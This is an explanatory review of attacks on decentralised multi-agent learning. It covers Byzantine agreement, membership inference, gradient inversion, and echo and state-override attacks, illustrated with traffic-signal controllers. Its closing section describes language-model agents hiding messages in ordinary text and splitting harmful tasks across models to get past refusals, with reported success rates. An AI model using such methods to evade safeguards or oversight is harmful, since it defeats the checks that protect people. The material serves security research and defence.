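# Byzantine and inference attacks on decentralised multi-agent learning

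## Learning without a central server, and three kinds of attack on it

Decentralised multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents train by exchanging messages directly with one another, without a central server to gather their data or merge what they have learned. An agent is a program that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and improves with experience. Engineers have proposed the approach for road networks, electricity grids and teams of robots, and some now apply it to groups of language models. It creates a security problem because agents can reveal private information in the messages they send and learn the wrong lesson from false messages they receive. Research on this problem draws on distributed computing, cryptography and reinforcement learning, and some terms have different meanings in different fields.

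### Five signals on one road

Five junctions along a main road, A to E, might each have a signal controller that keeps learning after the city installs it. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) uses a network of this kind to explain decentralised learning. Each controller observes only the queue lengths, arriving vehicles and waiting times at its own junction, and perhaps the phase that a neighbouring signal is showing.

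Each controller is an agent. At short intervals it takes an action, which for a traffic signal is choosing a phase (the set of approaches that get a green light). It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The controller in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) observes the queue in each lane and how long the car at the front has waited, picks a phase from a fixed set of safe ones, holds it for an interval, and receives a higher reward when delays and queues shrink. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximise the total reward over time.

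A signal can score well for a minute by pushing its whole queue onto the next junction, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. Agents therefore estimate a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from a given state under the current policy. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, define it in a form equivalent to

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | starting state s, policy π ]

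where E is the average over chance, the r's are successive rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment. The five controllers share the road, and a long green at B fills the queue at C. When that queue persists, C's controller cannot easily tell whether the cause is its own timing, B's outflow or a lack of space at D. Ding and Pournaras call this the credit assignment problem. It also makes an attacker harder to detect. In *BARD-MARL*, which tests ways of detecting compromised traffic signals, Murimi (2026) points out that a low reward at one junction may reflect congestion from elsewhere rather than misbehaviour.

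The *communication graph* shows which agents exchange messages. On this road it is a line, A–B–C–D–E, so C has two neighbours and A has one. Real graphs can change from hour to hour as links fail and recover.

Agents on such a graph can pool what they learn by *gossip averaging*, in which each agent repeatedly replaces a number it holds with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. Suppose one entry in each agent's value function records the delay, in seconds, that one more queued car will cause. After a day of separate learning, the entries for A to E are 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13. B, C and D each take the plain mean of their own number and their two neighbours'. A and E, which have one neighbour each, give their own number two-thirds of the weight. After one round, the entries are 8, 7, 4, 7 and 9. The total is still 35, and further rounds bring all five entries towards the mean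 of 7, even though A and E never exchange messages directly.

A 2018 scheme by Zhang and colleagues, which Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out step by step, builds learning on top of this averaging. Each agent has a *critic*, its estimate of value, and an *actor*, its policy. At every step the agent computes an error,

δ = (reward received − its running average reward) + value predicted now − value predicted a moment ago

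and shifts the critic's parameters in proportion to δ. It sends the adjusted parameters to its neighbours, and each agent then takes a weighted average of the parameters it holds and those it has received. The actor stays private, as do the raw rewards. The graph may even fall apart for a while, provided that over some bounded stretch of time every agent can reach every other indirectly. The result is that each controller learns to predict the average reward along the whole road while measuring only its own.

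### Central, federated and decentralised training

A city could organise the same five controllers in other ways, and the choice decides who gets to see what.

Under central training, the controllers send their observations, actions and rewards to one machine, which does the learning. In the most centralised version, according to *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025), one network receives measurements from every junction and sets every signal's timings, so the five controllers are effectively a single agent. In the version that Ding and Pournaras describe as the most common in current research, a central system trains the policies, and each agent then acts alone on what it observes locally.

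Federated learning keeps the raw records at the junctions. Each controller trains on its own experience for a while, then sends its parameters to a server, which averages them and sends the result back for the next round. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with "parallel" reinforcement learning, where agents send the server their trajectories, the full logs of what they observed, did and received. A federated server gets only updates, but it gets them from every agent. The same paper attributes federated learning's vulnerability to sabotage to its "decentralized nature", which must mean that the data and training are dispersed, since there is still a central server.

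Decentralised learning has no central server. Ding and Pournaras divide the learning cycle into local learning, exchange with neighbours, and aggregation, in which an agent blends the parameters it has received into its own. Some methods exchange critic parameters, some actor parameters, and some both. By design, no single machine receives everything, though every agent receives parameters from its neighbours. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the most dangerous attacker or creates more places from which to attack.

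Decentralised learning is also used for tasks with no shared environment, such as training one image classifier on photographs held by several hospitals. Ding and Pournaras separate this "decentralised federated learning" from the traffic case. One hospital's update can change another hospital's model but not its photographs, whereas a traffic controller also alters the traffic its neighbours learn from. A dishonest controller at C can therefore mislead B and D through both the parameters it sends and the cars it releases or holds back. Results about attacks on classifiers cover only attacks made through the parameters.

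### What "Byzantine" means

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on computers that must keep working when some of their components fail. Lamport presented the problem as a story because he had seen how much attention a good story brought to another puzzle. In the story, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. Lamport originally made the generals Albanian, but changed their nationality after a colleague pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might object.

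A Byzantine agent is a member that may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by sending different information to different neighbours. The term "Byzantine" originally described a component that gives conflicting information to different parts of a system, and it has since covered both faults, such as a broken sensor, and deliberate sabotage.

The paper's best-known result is the minimum number of controllers needed to reach agreement when some are dishonest. Suppose for now that every controller can message every other, and that controller A must send the others an instruction, either "hold" or "release". All honest receivers must act on the same instruction, and if A is honest, it must be the one A sent. Messages carry no signatures, so a controller can misreport what another told it.

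If one of three controllers is a traitor, the other two cannot guarantee that they will act alike and obey any order from an honest controller. Suppose A is honest and sends "hold" to B and C, but C is a traitor and tells B that A said "release". Now suppose A is the traitor and sends "hold" to B and "release" to C, which C truthfully reports to B. B receives the same messages in both cases, so because it must obey A in the first, it will also obey A in the second. By the same reasoning, C will obey the "release" it received from A. In the second case, B therefore holds and C releases, although both are honest.

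Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of traitors, *m*. Suppose a procedure let a group of 3*m* or fewer members withstand *m* traitors. Three controllers could run it by each simulating about a third of the group, at most *m* members apiece. A single traitor among the three would corrupt at most *m* simulated members, so the procedure would still work. The three controllers would then withstand one traitor, which is impossible, as just shown. Withstanding *m* traitors therefore requires at least 3*m* + 1 members, or four for one traitor and seven for two.

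Four are also enough to handle one traitor, but they need an extra round of messages. A sends its instruction to B, C and D. Each of them repeats it to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values it holds. If D lies, B still has two true copies and only one false one. If A is the traitor and sends conflicting instructions, B, C and D still end up with the same three values, so they make the same decision.

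The paper shows that the limit of one-third also applies to approximate agreement, such as when generals must attack within ten minutes of one another. Agreement is therefore no easier for learning agents just because their numbers need only be close. However, the bound concerns only agreement, and learning involves more than that. A controller that can check a neighbour's message against its own traffic has information that the generals lack, so the tolerance of a particular learning rule has to be calculated separately.

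With unforgeable signatures, the honest members can agree however many traitors there are. If A signs "hold" for B and "release" for C, B and C can compare the messages and find A's signature on both. Signatures don't help if A tells everyone the same lie. Lamport and colleagues note that their procedures ensure everyone uses the same input, but a faulty input device can still supply a meaningless one.

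The five controllers on the line A–B–C–D–E are more vulnerable to traitors than five controllers that are all directly linked. For networks with missing links, the paper's unsigned procedure tolerates *m* traitors only if every member has at least 3*m* neighbours with separate routes onward to the rest. Even one traitor would therefore require three neighbours each, and no controller on this road has more than two. With signatures, the honest members only need to reach one another through honest intermediaries, but a traitor at C cuts A and B off from D and E. Plain gossip averaging has no relaying or cross-checking. If C keeps sending 0 to B and 20 to D instead of averaging, and nobody is learning anything new, the entries at A and B drift to 0 while those at D and E drift to 20.

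### Eavesdropping, inference and Byzantine attack

An *eavesdropper* reads messages or watches behaviour without altering anything. *Inference* means deducing information from what was observed, such as a junction's traffic records, the rewards its operator has chosen, the policy, or the habits of people who drive through. In a *Byzantine attack*, the attacker actively deviates from the protocol. A defence against one of these may be useless against another.

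| | Eavesdropping | Inference | Byzantine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker does** | Gains access to signals | Deduces hidden facts from them | Departs from the protocol |
| **Outsider on a link** | Reads what B and C send each other | Works out C's queues from C's messages | Alters or drops messages between honest controllers (a *Byzantine edge attack*) |
| **Member** | Stores everything its neighbours send | Compares a neighbour's successive messages to deduce its rewards | Sends different false values to each neighbour, or shows the wrong phase |
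| **Coordinator, where there is one** | Keeps every update that arrives | Reconstructs one junction's records from its update | Returns a doctored model to some or all controllers |
| **During training** | Collects parameters and updates | Tests whether a record was in the training data (*membership inference*) or rebuilds data from an update (*gradient inversion*) | Poisons the shared value function |
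| **During execution** | Logs phases, timings and any messages | Deduces the policy, or the reward behind it | Reports false queues or chooses harmful phases |
| **During continued learning** | Collects updates and behaviour side by side | Checks guesses from one against the other | Causes congestion today and bad habits tomorrow |
| **What the attacker wants** | Access | Knowledge of data, rewards, policies or road users | Congestion, an advantage for one route, or a failure to learn |

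An agent that follows every rule but tries to learn others' secrets from what it receives is *honest-but-curious*. This label and the Byzantine one can apply to the same agent. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) treats every agent as possibly curious and some as Byzantine too, and notes that if all the curious agents pool what they receive, this has the same effect as having an eavesdropper on the network.

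Papers make different assumptions about where the curious party is, and these affect how much protection their guarantees give. *P4* (2024), a design for peer-to-peer learning, assumes encrypted channels that no outsider can read or modify. The "outsider" row of the table therefore doesn't apply, which leaves the members, who must decrypt messages to use them. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025), clients pass a model around a ring, and the adversary sees every version of it, either as a participant or by listening on the channel. This is a more demanding test of privacy, but the paper also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it offers no protection against a client that passes on a corrupted model.

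Byzantine members can attack at different points during training or after it. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes *data poisoning*, where malicious agents corrupt their own training trajectories and then compute an honest update from them, from *model poisoning*, where they craft the update itself. Attacks after training can be cruder. Murimi simulated traffic signals that always show the same phase, signals whose queue readings are inverted or noisy, and groups of signals that all favour one phase. Several of these controllers run the junction badly without sending any false messages.

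The attacker in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* falls outside the table because it is not a member of the learning system and touches none of its links. It fabricates the reports that vehicles send to the signal, which changes the traffic the controller observes. Cryptography does not protect those reports if the attacker has stolen credentials. An honest controller among the five can therefore send its neighbours wrong parameters without appearing to deviate.

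### Training, execution and a misleading phrase

Most of the literature assumes that agents finish learning before they are deployed. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides earlier work into training-time and test-time attacks. Training-time attacks manipulate rewards, observations or the environment so that agents learn a policy the attacker has chosen. Test-time attacks degrade the performance of a policy that has already been trained. The paper describes multi-agent systems as "arguably more vulnerable when deployed", because interfering with training is often not feasible.

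When controllers keep learning on the street, the same attack can be both a test-time and a training-time attack. A false queue report at C makes C choose a bad phase now, which is a test-time attack. C then learns from the episode and sends the altered parameters to B and D, which is a training-time attack that requires no access to the laboratory. A study of policies that no longer learn measures only the immediate damage.

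In this literature, "inference-time attack" usually means an attack on a trained model while it is running, not an attempt to deduce secrets. Machine-learning engineers call running a trained model "inference". *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies "inference-time observation attacks", in which an adversary slightly changes the sensor readings of a few randomly chosen agents. The attack counts as effective if it raises the safety cost at all, and as stealthy if the loss of task reward stays below a set tolerance. In the table's terms, this is active interference during execution, and the adversary deduces nothing private.

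### How listening helps an attacker choose a lie

The three activities are most useful to an attacker in sequence. Under the averaging scheme described above, an outsider who can read the links on both sides of C sees the parameters that B, C and D send. The weights are part of a published protocol, so the outsider can calculate what C holds after averaging. When C sends its next message, the outsider subtracts the calculated values from the new ones. The difference is C's own correction, and its size depends on C's latest reward. A few weeks of this would give a fair picture of when C is close to gridlock. A camera on the signal heads would add a record of which phase C chose each time.

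With that material, the outsider can build a copy of C's policy and test attacks on it. If the outsider later gains control of B, it can choose the false value, and the hour to send it, that will change C's behaviour most while staying within the normal spread of B's messages. Without eavesdropping first, it would have to guess both, and a bad guess would be easy to notice.

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) demonstrated part of this sequence. It studied adversaries who could not inspect the target's parameters or interact with its environment, and could only overhear the actions and rewards passing between agent and environment. These adversaries trained stand-in models on related tasks and found inputs that disrupted them. The same inputs also disrupted the real agent. The experiment involved agents learning alone, so it supports the step from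 overhearing to attack but does not show how far a lie would then spread through a network. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that copying a policy by imitation requires matched pairs of observations and actions, or the chance to query the policy, and that attackers often lack such access to deployed systems.

An attacker also doesn't always need to eavesdrop. A signal stuck on one phase does harm without knowing anything about its neighbours, and the fake-report attack is named for how little information it uses. Prior knowledge makes an attack more precise and harder to detect. Protecting the messages will therefore make some Byzantine attacks less precise and easier to detect, but it won't prevent those that need little information.

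### How existing surveys divide the field

Several surveys classify attacks on reinforcement learning or on distributed learning, and their categories cut across the ones above.

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, are closest to deployed multi-agent systems. From 57 papers on attacks during execution, they derive five "attack vectors": an adversary can alter an agent's actions, alter its observations, intercept and change messages between agents, send malicious messages, or behave in the shared environment in a way that leads the target into trouble. Changing messages in transit corresponds to a Byzantine edge attack, and sending malicious messages corresponds to a lying member. But they define an attack as intentional manipulation that reduces performance, which excludes an adversary who only listens. Their scheme takes the attacker's knowledge (full, partial or none) as given and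 does not classify how the attacker obtained it, which is where eavesdropping and inference would belong.

Lei and colleagues do include privacy. They separate security attacks, which disrupt learning or behaviour, from privacy attacks, which extract information, and sort each kind by whether it concerns the state, action, environment or reward. This is a helpful inventory of what attackers can steal or corrupt, but it does not sort attacks by the attacker's position, so an outside eavesdropper and a participating agent can fall under the same heading.

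*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) has the scheme closest to the division into three kinds of attack. Its notation distinguishes the inputs an attacker changes from the inputs and outputs the attacker only monitors, and the goals it lists range from minimising the agent's reward to stealing a copy of its model. Its main example is one car learning to drive among others, without combining its parameters with those of its neighbours.

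*Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts threats to the exchange by whether participants share data, models, extracted knowledge or results. At every level, they share it with a central server. Neither this survey, which assumes a coordinator, nor one that leaves out training covers a team like the five controllers, which has no server and never stops training. Evidence about such teams has to come from similar cases, and each time it matters which of the team's features the similar case lacks.

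### Three defences

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of several agents' messages, so a recipient can compute the average without seeing any individual message. Cheruiyot and colleagues caution that this kind of secure computation adds significant computational overhead.

*Differential privacy* guarantees that one record changes what an observer sees only slightly. Agents obtain this guarantee by adding random noise. Formally, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε plus a small allowance δ, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The ring design described earlier applies the guarantee to every model that a client passes on, so it can allow for an adversary that reads them all. The noise also degrades learning somewhat.

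*Robust aggregation* replaces plain averaging with a rule that limits the effect of false values, such as discarding extremes or taking the median. If C holds 4, D sends 7 and a dishonest B sends 100, the mean is 37 and the median is 7. B can still place the median anywhere between 4 and 7 by choosing which number it sends.

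## The case that removing the server multiplies the attackers

Many designers of decentralised learning give privacy as a reason for removing the server, usually without testing whether it helps. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso tested this in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, and concluded that decentralised learning "does not offer any security advantage over federated learning". They argue that without a server, any member with enough links can read every member's update and decide every member's model, which only the server can do in a federated system. Each member must therefore trust many powerful parties instead of one.

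They studied a common protocol called D-PSGD. In each round, an agent takes a training step on its own data, sends the resulting parameters to all its neighbours, and then replaces its parameters with the plain average of its own and theirs. If every agent is linked to every other, the result is the same as in federated averaging, so any difference in security must come from who sees and sends the individual messages.

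### A neighbour's update mostly reflects its own data

If the five traffic controllers used this protocol, A would take the unweighted mean of its own parameters and B's. When E takes a training step, D averages the result with two other sets of parameters, so E's step gets a weight of one-third. C then gives D's message a weight of one-third, B gives C's message one-third, and A gives B's message one-half. E's step therefore reaches A after four rounds with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/54, whereas B's step reaches A after one round with a weight of 1/2.

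Pasquini and colleagues use a chain like this to explain *local generalisation*, their term for a model in a sparse network fitting nearby agents' data better than distant agents' data. When they trained models along the chain, the first agent's model had a loss on each other agent's training data that rose with that agent's distance. Membership inference exploits differences like this, because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. Federated averaging avoids the gap between near and distant agents by giving every member's step equal weight and returning the same model to everyone.

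The gap closes once all the agents hold the same parameters, which is called consensus. Until then, each agent's messages reveal more about its own records than about any other agent's.

### What a member can see and send

In each round, a decentralised member receives separate parameters from each neighbour, while a federated user receives only the average. Pasquini and colleagues call this advantage *system knowledge*. Each message summarises a different part of the network, so an attacker can subtract some from others to isolate one agent's contribution. Encrypting the links doesn't stop a member from doing this because, unlike an outsider, it gets the messages through the protocol.

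Members also have more influence over one another. A plain average gives each of *m* participants a weight of 1/*m*, so one attacker in a federated system of 100 members has 1% of the weight. In a decentralised network where each agent averages its own parameters with those of four neighbours, an attacker has 20% of the weight at each neighbour. A small weight limits an attacker's influence only if something also limits the size of an update, since the attacker could otherwise compensate by sending a very large one.

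In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) tested the effect of sparse links among nine agents, one of them Byzantine. The attacker tried to push the honest agents' models apart. They kept the attacker's number of links constant while adding links between the honest agents, from a ring to four neighbours each, then to a complete graph. The honest models ended up furthest apart in the ring and closest together in the complete graph.

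A decentralised attacker can also equivocate, or send different messages to different neighbours, as the traitors did in the Byzantine generals problem. A federated user sends one update to the server, and everyone receives the same result. To test equivocation separately, Raynal and colleagues used a complete graph, where an attacker has the same weight as in federated learning. The decentralised attacker sent each neighbour a slightly noisy copy of that neighbour's own update, while the federated attacker could only send the server a noisy copy of the average. Accuracy fell further in the decentralised system. Raynal and colleagues attribute the whole difference to equivocation, but the attacker also needed to see each neighbour's individual update, so the experiment doesn't fully separate equivocation from system knowledge.

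Raynal and colleagues' "sandtrap" attack uses equivocation to isolate a single agent. The attacker sends the victim an update that cancels out those from the victim's other neighbours, and sends everyone else an ordinary-looking average that leaves the victim out. A federated user cannot single out a victim in this way. The attack was tested on agents learning to recognise handwritten digits. Different agents held different digits, so an agent learning alone would see few of them. The agents used a robust aggregation rule that limits how far any neighbour can move an agent's model. On a grid-like network, average accuracy was 83.9% without an attack. Under attack, the victim's accuracy was 15.4% and the other honest agents' was 62.1%.

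### Why adding or removing links does not solve the problem

More links spread each agent's data more evenly and reduce every neighbour's weight, but they let each agent see more individual updates. Pasquini and colleagues consider this conflict fundamental.

The table applies their reasoning to the five controllers, with an attacker at B. It leaves out the first round, when every agent starts from the same parameters, and the period after consensus.

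| Arrangement | Individual updates the attacker receives each round | Its weight in another controller's average | Whose training step it can calculate exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line** | 2 | 1/2 at A, 1/3 at C | A's |
| **Ring** | 2 | 1/3 at A and C | Nobody's |
| **Every pair linked** | 4 | 1/5 everywhere | All four others' |
| **Federated, attacker is a member** | None | 1/5 of the shared model | Nobody's |
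| **Federated, attacker runs the server** | 5 | Chooses the model outright | All five |

On the line, B can calculate A's step because A receives messages only from B. On a ring, A also receives messages from E that B never sees, so B can't calculate the step exactly. But A's messages still mostly reflect data from A and its neighbours, and B can still run membership inference on them.

From this, Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no graph protects honest agents from a curious member as well as federated learning protects them from a curious user. Incomplete graphs suffer from local generalisation, and complete graphs expose everyone's individual updates. The comparison is between ordinary members and favours federated learning only if the server is trustworthy. Pasquini and colleagues accept that current federated deployments rely on a trustworthy server. A dishonest server already has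 all the powers listed in the last row, which is partly why Ji and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about which design is weaker.

The claim that any member can become as powerful as a server also depends on members choosing their own neighbours. Many decentralised protocols allow this, and their designers count it as an advantage. A city that wires each traffic controller only to the adjacent junctions does not allow it, so an attacker at B cannot choose to connect to D. Pasquini and colleagues reply that a large open network would need a central authority to enforce such limits, and that a malicious authority could design the graph to suit itself.

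### Membership inference in practice

In most of their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They also used STL10, another photograph collection. Each agent received an equal random share of the training images.

The experiments used three kinds of communication graph. The first was a *torus*, a grid whose opposite edges join up, so every agent has four neighbours. It was meant to be a good case for decentralised learning, because information spreads through it quickly. The second was a random regular graph, in which every agent has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours. The third was a real social network of 32 people, in which the number of contacts varies from person to person and averages 5.74.

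To test membership, the attacker ran an image through a neighbour's model and guessed that the image was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label passed a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best, so the results show what this test could achieve under ideal conditions. They averaged the results over 16 runs, each with a different attacker picked at random.

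Pasquini and colleagues compared federated and decentralised models with the same *generalisation error*, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, because the two learn at different speeds and comparing them after the same number of rounds would be misleading. The attack on neighbours' updates was more accurate than the equivalent attack on the federated average until the agents approached consensus, when the two became about equal. Early in training, the attack on neighbours' updates worked even when the generalisation error was close to zero and the federated model revealed almost nothing.

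Other results are consistent with sparse links causing the leakage. In networks of 36 agents, leakage fell as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 6, 12 and 24. It rose when the torus grew to 64 agents, still with four neighbours each, and when agents took two or three training steps between exchanges. A smaller image model and a film-review classifier showed a similar pattern.

An attacker can also combine its neighbours' updates, which Pasquini and colleagues call *functional marginalisation*. Suppose the attacker and one neighbour both hold 4, while the victim sends 5. The attacker treats 5 as the average of three numbers, two of which are 4, so the third must be 7. It then tests the 7, which should reflect the victim's data more closely than the 5. The 4s only approximate what the rest of the network contributed, so the method worked poorly early in training, when agents' models differed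 widely, and much better later, when they were similar. An attacker can see how far apart its neighbours' models are and choose the better method for each round.

*Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that better mixing reduces leakage. The researchers simulated networks of up to 150 agents on four datasets, with an attack that would be 50% accurate by guessing. When each agent had two fixed neighbours, the attack was 72% to 99% accurate, depending on the dataset, at the point where the models performed best. When the neighbours kept changing, accuracy fell to between 67% and 95%. Having more neighbours also reduced leakage. But the simulated attacker could see every agent's model regardless of the graph, so the experiment measures the benefit of extra links without the added risk of letting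 each member see more models.

They also found that models with the same generalisation error sometimes leaked very different amounts. Overfitting early in training left leakage that later improvement did not remove. Matching models by generalisation error, as Pasquini and colleagues did, may therefore not be an entirely fair comparison. But their equal division of the data may have made decentralised learning look safer than it would be in practice. Touat and colleagues found that leakage increased significantly when agents held different mixtures of data, as traffic controllers at different junctions would.

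### Recovering a neighbour's training step

Gradient inversion normally requires both the parameters an agent started from and the gradient it calculated. A federated server has both. A decentralised agent sends its parameters only after taking the gradient step, so a neighbour must work out the starting parameters.

A member can recover a victim's gradient if it receives messages from all the victim's neighbours. Suppose that in the last round the victim sent 2, the attacker sent 6 and a third agent sent 7. The victim averaged them, so it began this round at 5. It now sends 4.9, which means its training step was −0.1. The attacker divides this step by the learning rate, a published setting, to get the gradient.

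An attacker that doesn't know who the victim's neighbours are can work it out by trying different groups of the agents it hears from and seeing which group's average is closest to the victim's new message. Leaving out the third agent gives a starting point of 4 and an implied step of 0.9, while leaving out the attacker gives 4.5 and 0.4. A single training step is normally small, so the correct group is easy to identify, especially when the attacker can compare every parameter in the model. This works only if the attacker hears from all the victim's neighbours, and it takes two consecutive rounds.

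Pasquini and colleagues used the recovered gradient to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from a batch of 16. The reconstructions were as good as a federated server would have obtained with the same settings. Other attacks can reach agents that aren't the attacker's neighbours.

Secure aggregation would hide the individual messages, but Pasquini and colleagues show that an attacker who controls two agents can sometimes get around it. If one agent receives a sum that includes the victim's update and the other receives the same sum without it, the attacker can subtract one from the other to recover the update. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) extends this to colluding agents in asymmetric networks, who recovered individual updates and then reconstructed the training data.

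### Sending a victim's own data back to it

An honest-but-curious agent can carry out the attacks described so far. In the *echo attack*, a Byzantine agent makes its victim leak more information. It isolates the victim's contribution by functional marginalisation and sends it back to the victim and to its other neighbours. The victim then averages its own contribution in again, and the other neighbours pass on more of it. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't need to know what task the network is learning.

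Pasquini and colleagues report that the attack raised generalisation error fourfold. In an appendix, they report that the victim's generalisation error was about ten times that of other agents, in a test with 36 agents connected in a torus and trained on CIFAR-100. They do not reconcile the two figures, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Victims with fewer neighbours leaked more, as expected from the influence argument. The leakage remained high even after the agents reached consensus, because the attack had changed the model they agreed on. A federated user sees only the average, so it has no individual contribution to send back.

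### Overwriting a victim's model

The *state-override attack* goes further and lets a member choose another agent's parameters. Suppose a victim's own update is 2, its honest neighbour sends 4, and the attacker wants the victim to end up with 10. The victim averages three numbers, so they must add up to 30. The attacker sends 24, and (2 + 4 + 24) / 3 = 10.

In general, the attacker sends

*m* × (the value it wants) − (the sum of all the other updates)

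where *m* is the number of updates in the average, including the victim's and the attacker's. It does this for every parameter in the model. It can attack several agents in the same round by sending each a different update.

To overwrite a victim, the attacker must see the updates from all the victim's other neighbours. On the line of controllers, B can overwrite A because B is A's only neighbour. If A's update is 2, B sends 18 to make the average 10. B cannot do the same to C unless it also learns what D sends.

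The attacker does best if it sees everyone else's messages before sending its own. If the protocol makes everybody send at once, the attacker can use the previous round's updates instead. In a test on a small network, Pasquini and colleagues found that this still gave the attacker control of at least 98.7% of the victim's state.

An attacker that controls the victim's model can reconstruct its training data better. It first overwrites the model with parameters that make gradients store more detail about the data. In the next round, it receives the victim's update, subtracts the parameters it planted, and inverts the gradient that remains. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct STL10 images from a batch of 64.

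Raynal and colleagues used the same attack for sabotage by setting the target to an all-zero model. They tested it on the handwritten-digit task with the same robust aggregation rule. The rule slowed the attack, but within 150 rounds every agent had effectively adopted the useless model, and accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing. In these experiments the attacker knew every message on the network. The researchers call this very unlikely in practice, but add that an attacker who can choose its neighbours could connect to everyone.

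The attack also exploits a weakness in plain averaging, which accepts the message 24 even though it looks suspicious next to 2 and 4, because nothing limits the size of an update. A federated user could exploit the same flaw. All federated users start each round from the same known parameters and move only a small step, so a malicious user can predict the other updates well and cancel most of their effect. A server that limits the size of updates would prevent this. Decentralisation adds the ability to target one victim and obtain that victim's own gradient. A federated user could do neither, even without a limit on updates, and would receive only the new average.

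### From classifiers to reinforcement learning

Pasquini and colleagues tested only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but some of their results depend only on how agents combine numbers. If traffic controllers average critic parameters in the same way, an attacker can override a neighbour's critic or calculate its latest training step, whatever produced that step. It is less clear what the attacker could then learn.

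He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the gradient of a value function is difficult to invert partly because it combines the agent's prediction error with information about the state it was in, and different combinations can give the same result. For example, a critic with a single parameter might predict value by multiplying that parameter by the queue length. Its training step is proportional to the prediction error times the queue length, so a queue of 4 with an error of 3 produces the same step as a queue of 6 with an error of 2.

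The attacker in He and Anle's work uses prior knowledge to choose between such possibilities. It knows the typical states and the plausible range of rewards, and has a model of how each action changes the environment. It also has a sample equal to 0.3% of the training data. With this help, it reconstructed data from control and driving tasks. A neighbouring traffic controller might already have much of this knowledge, since it can observe similar traffic and send cars down the same road.

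Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, show that reinforcement learning can also make reconstruction easier. Their attack targets agents that navigate using a camera. Successive images resemble one another, so each recovered image helps the attack recover the next. In scenes absent from its training data, the attack recovered nearly all the agent's actions and reconstructed images with a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range.

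Both studies involve a central server. In Bhujel and colleagues' study the server is the attacker, while in He and Anle's the attacker hijacks the gradients that agents upload to the server. A decentralised member that recovered the same gradients could in principle run the same attacks, but neither study tests this. Bhujel and colleagues also assume that agents send a separate gradient for every time step, in order. Combining several steps into one update may weaken the attack. They recover actions from the gradient of the policy, which the five controllers never send under their actor-critic scheme.

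The local generalisation results are even harder to extrapolate to traffic control. A traffic controller continually collects new records, and its decisions affect what they contain. In the classifier experiments, the extra leakage disappeared as agents reached consensus. A team that keeps learning from changing traffic may never fully reach consensus, which would leave its members exposed for longer. These studies did not measure whether that happens.

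### Threats from free-form interaction

The argument so far concerns agents that exchange parameters under fixed rules. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, makes a broader case about agents, such as language models, that can say anything to one another. This freedom lets agents handle tasks their designers did not foresee, but it also lets them hide messages in ordinary text, pass on malicious instructions, or divide a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. Schroeder de Witt argues that securing each agent separately cannot prevent such threats, because the harm may not be visible in any one agent's behaviour. Federated learning's protections don't cover these threats either, because those protections assume largely cooperative participants working on a shared training task.

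One of his examples is an experiment by Jones and colleagues with two older language models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards removed was less capable but willing. An attacker who split the work between them produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using either model alone. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the danger. Similarly, several agents with limited access could each learn a harmless fact and together reveal a private one.

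Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested the broader claim by giving harmful tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. With GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. A coordinator with two specialists completed 38%, apparently because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking part of the task. But a coordinator that directed one assistant step by step completed only 3%. On harmful coding tasks, the single agent completed 9.4% and every team completed more, up to 25.6%.

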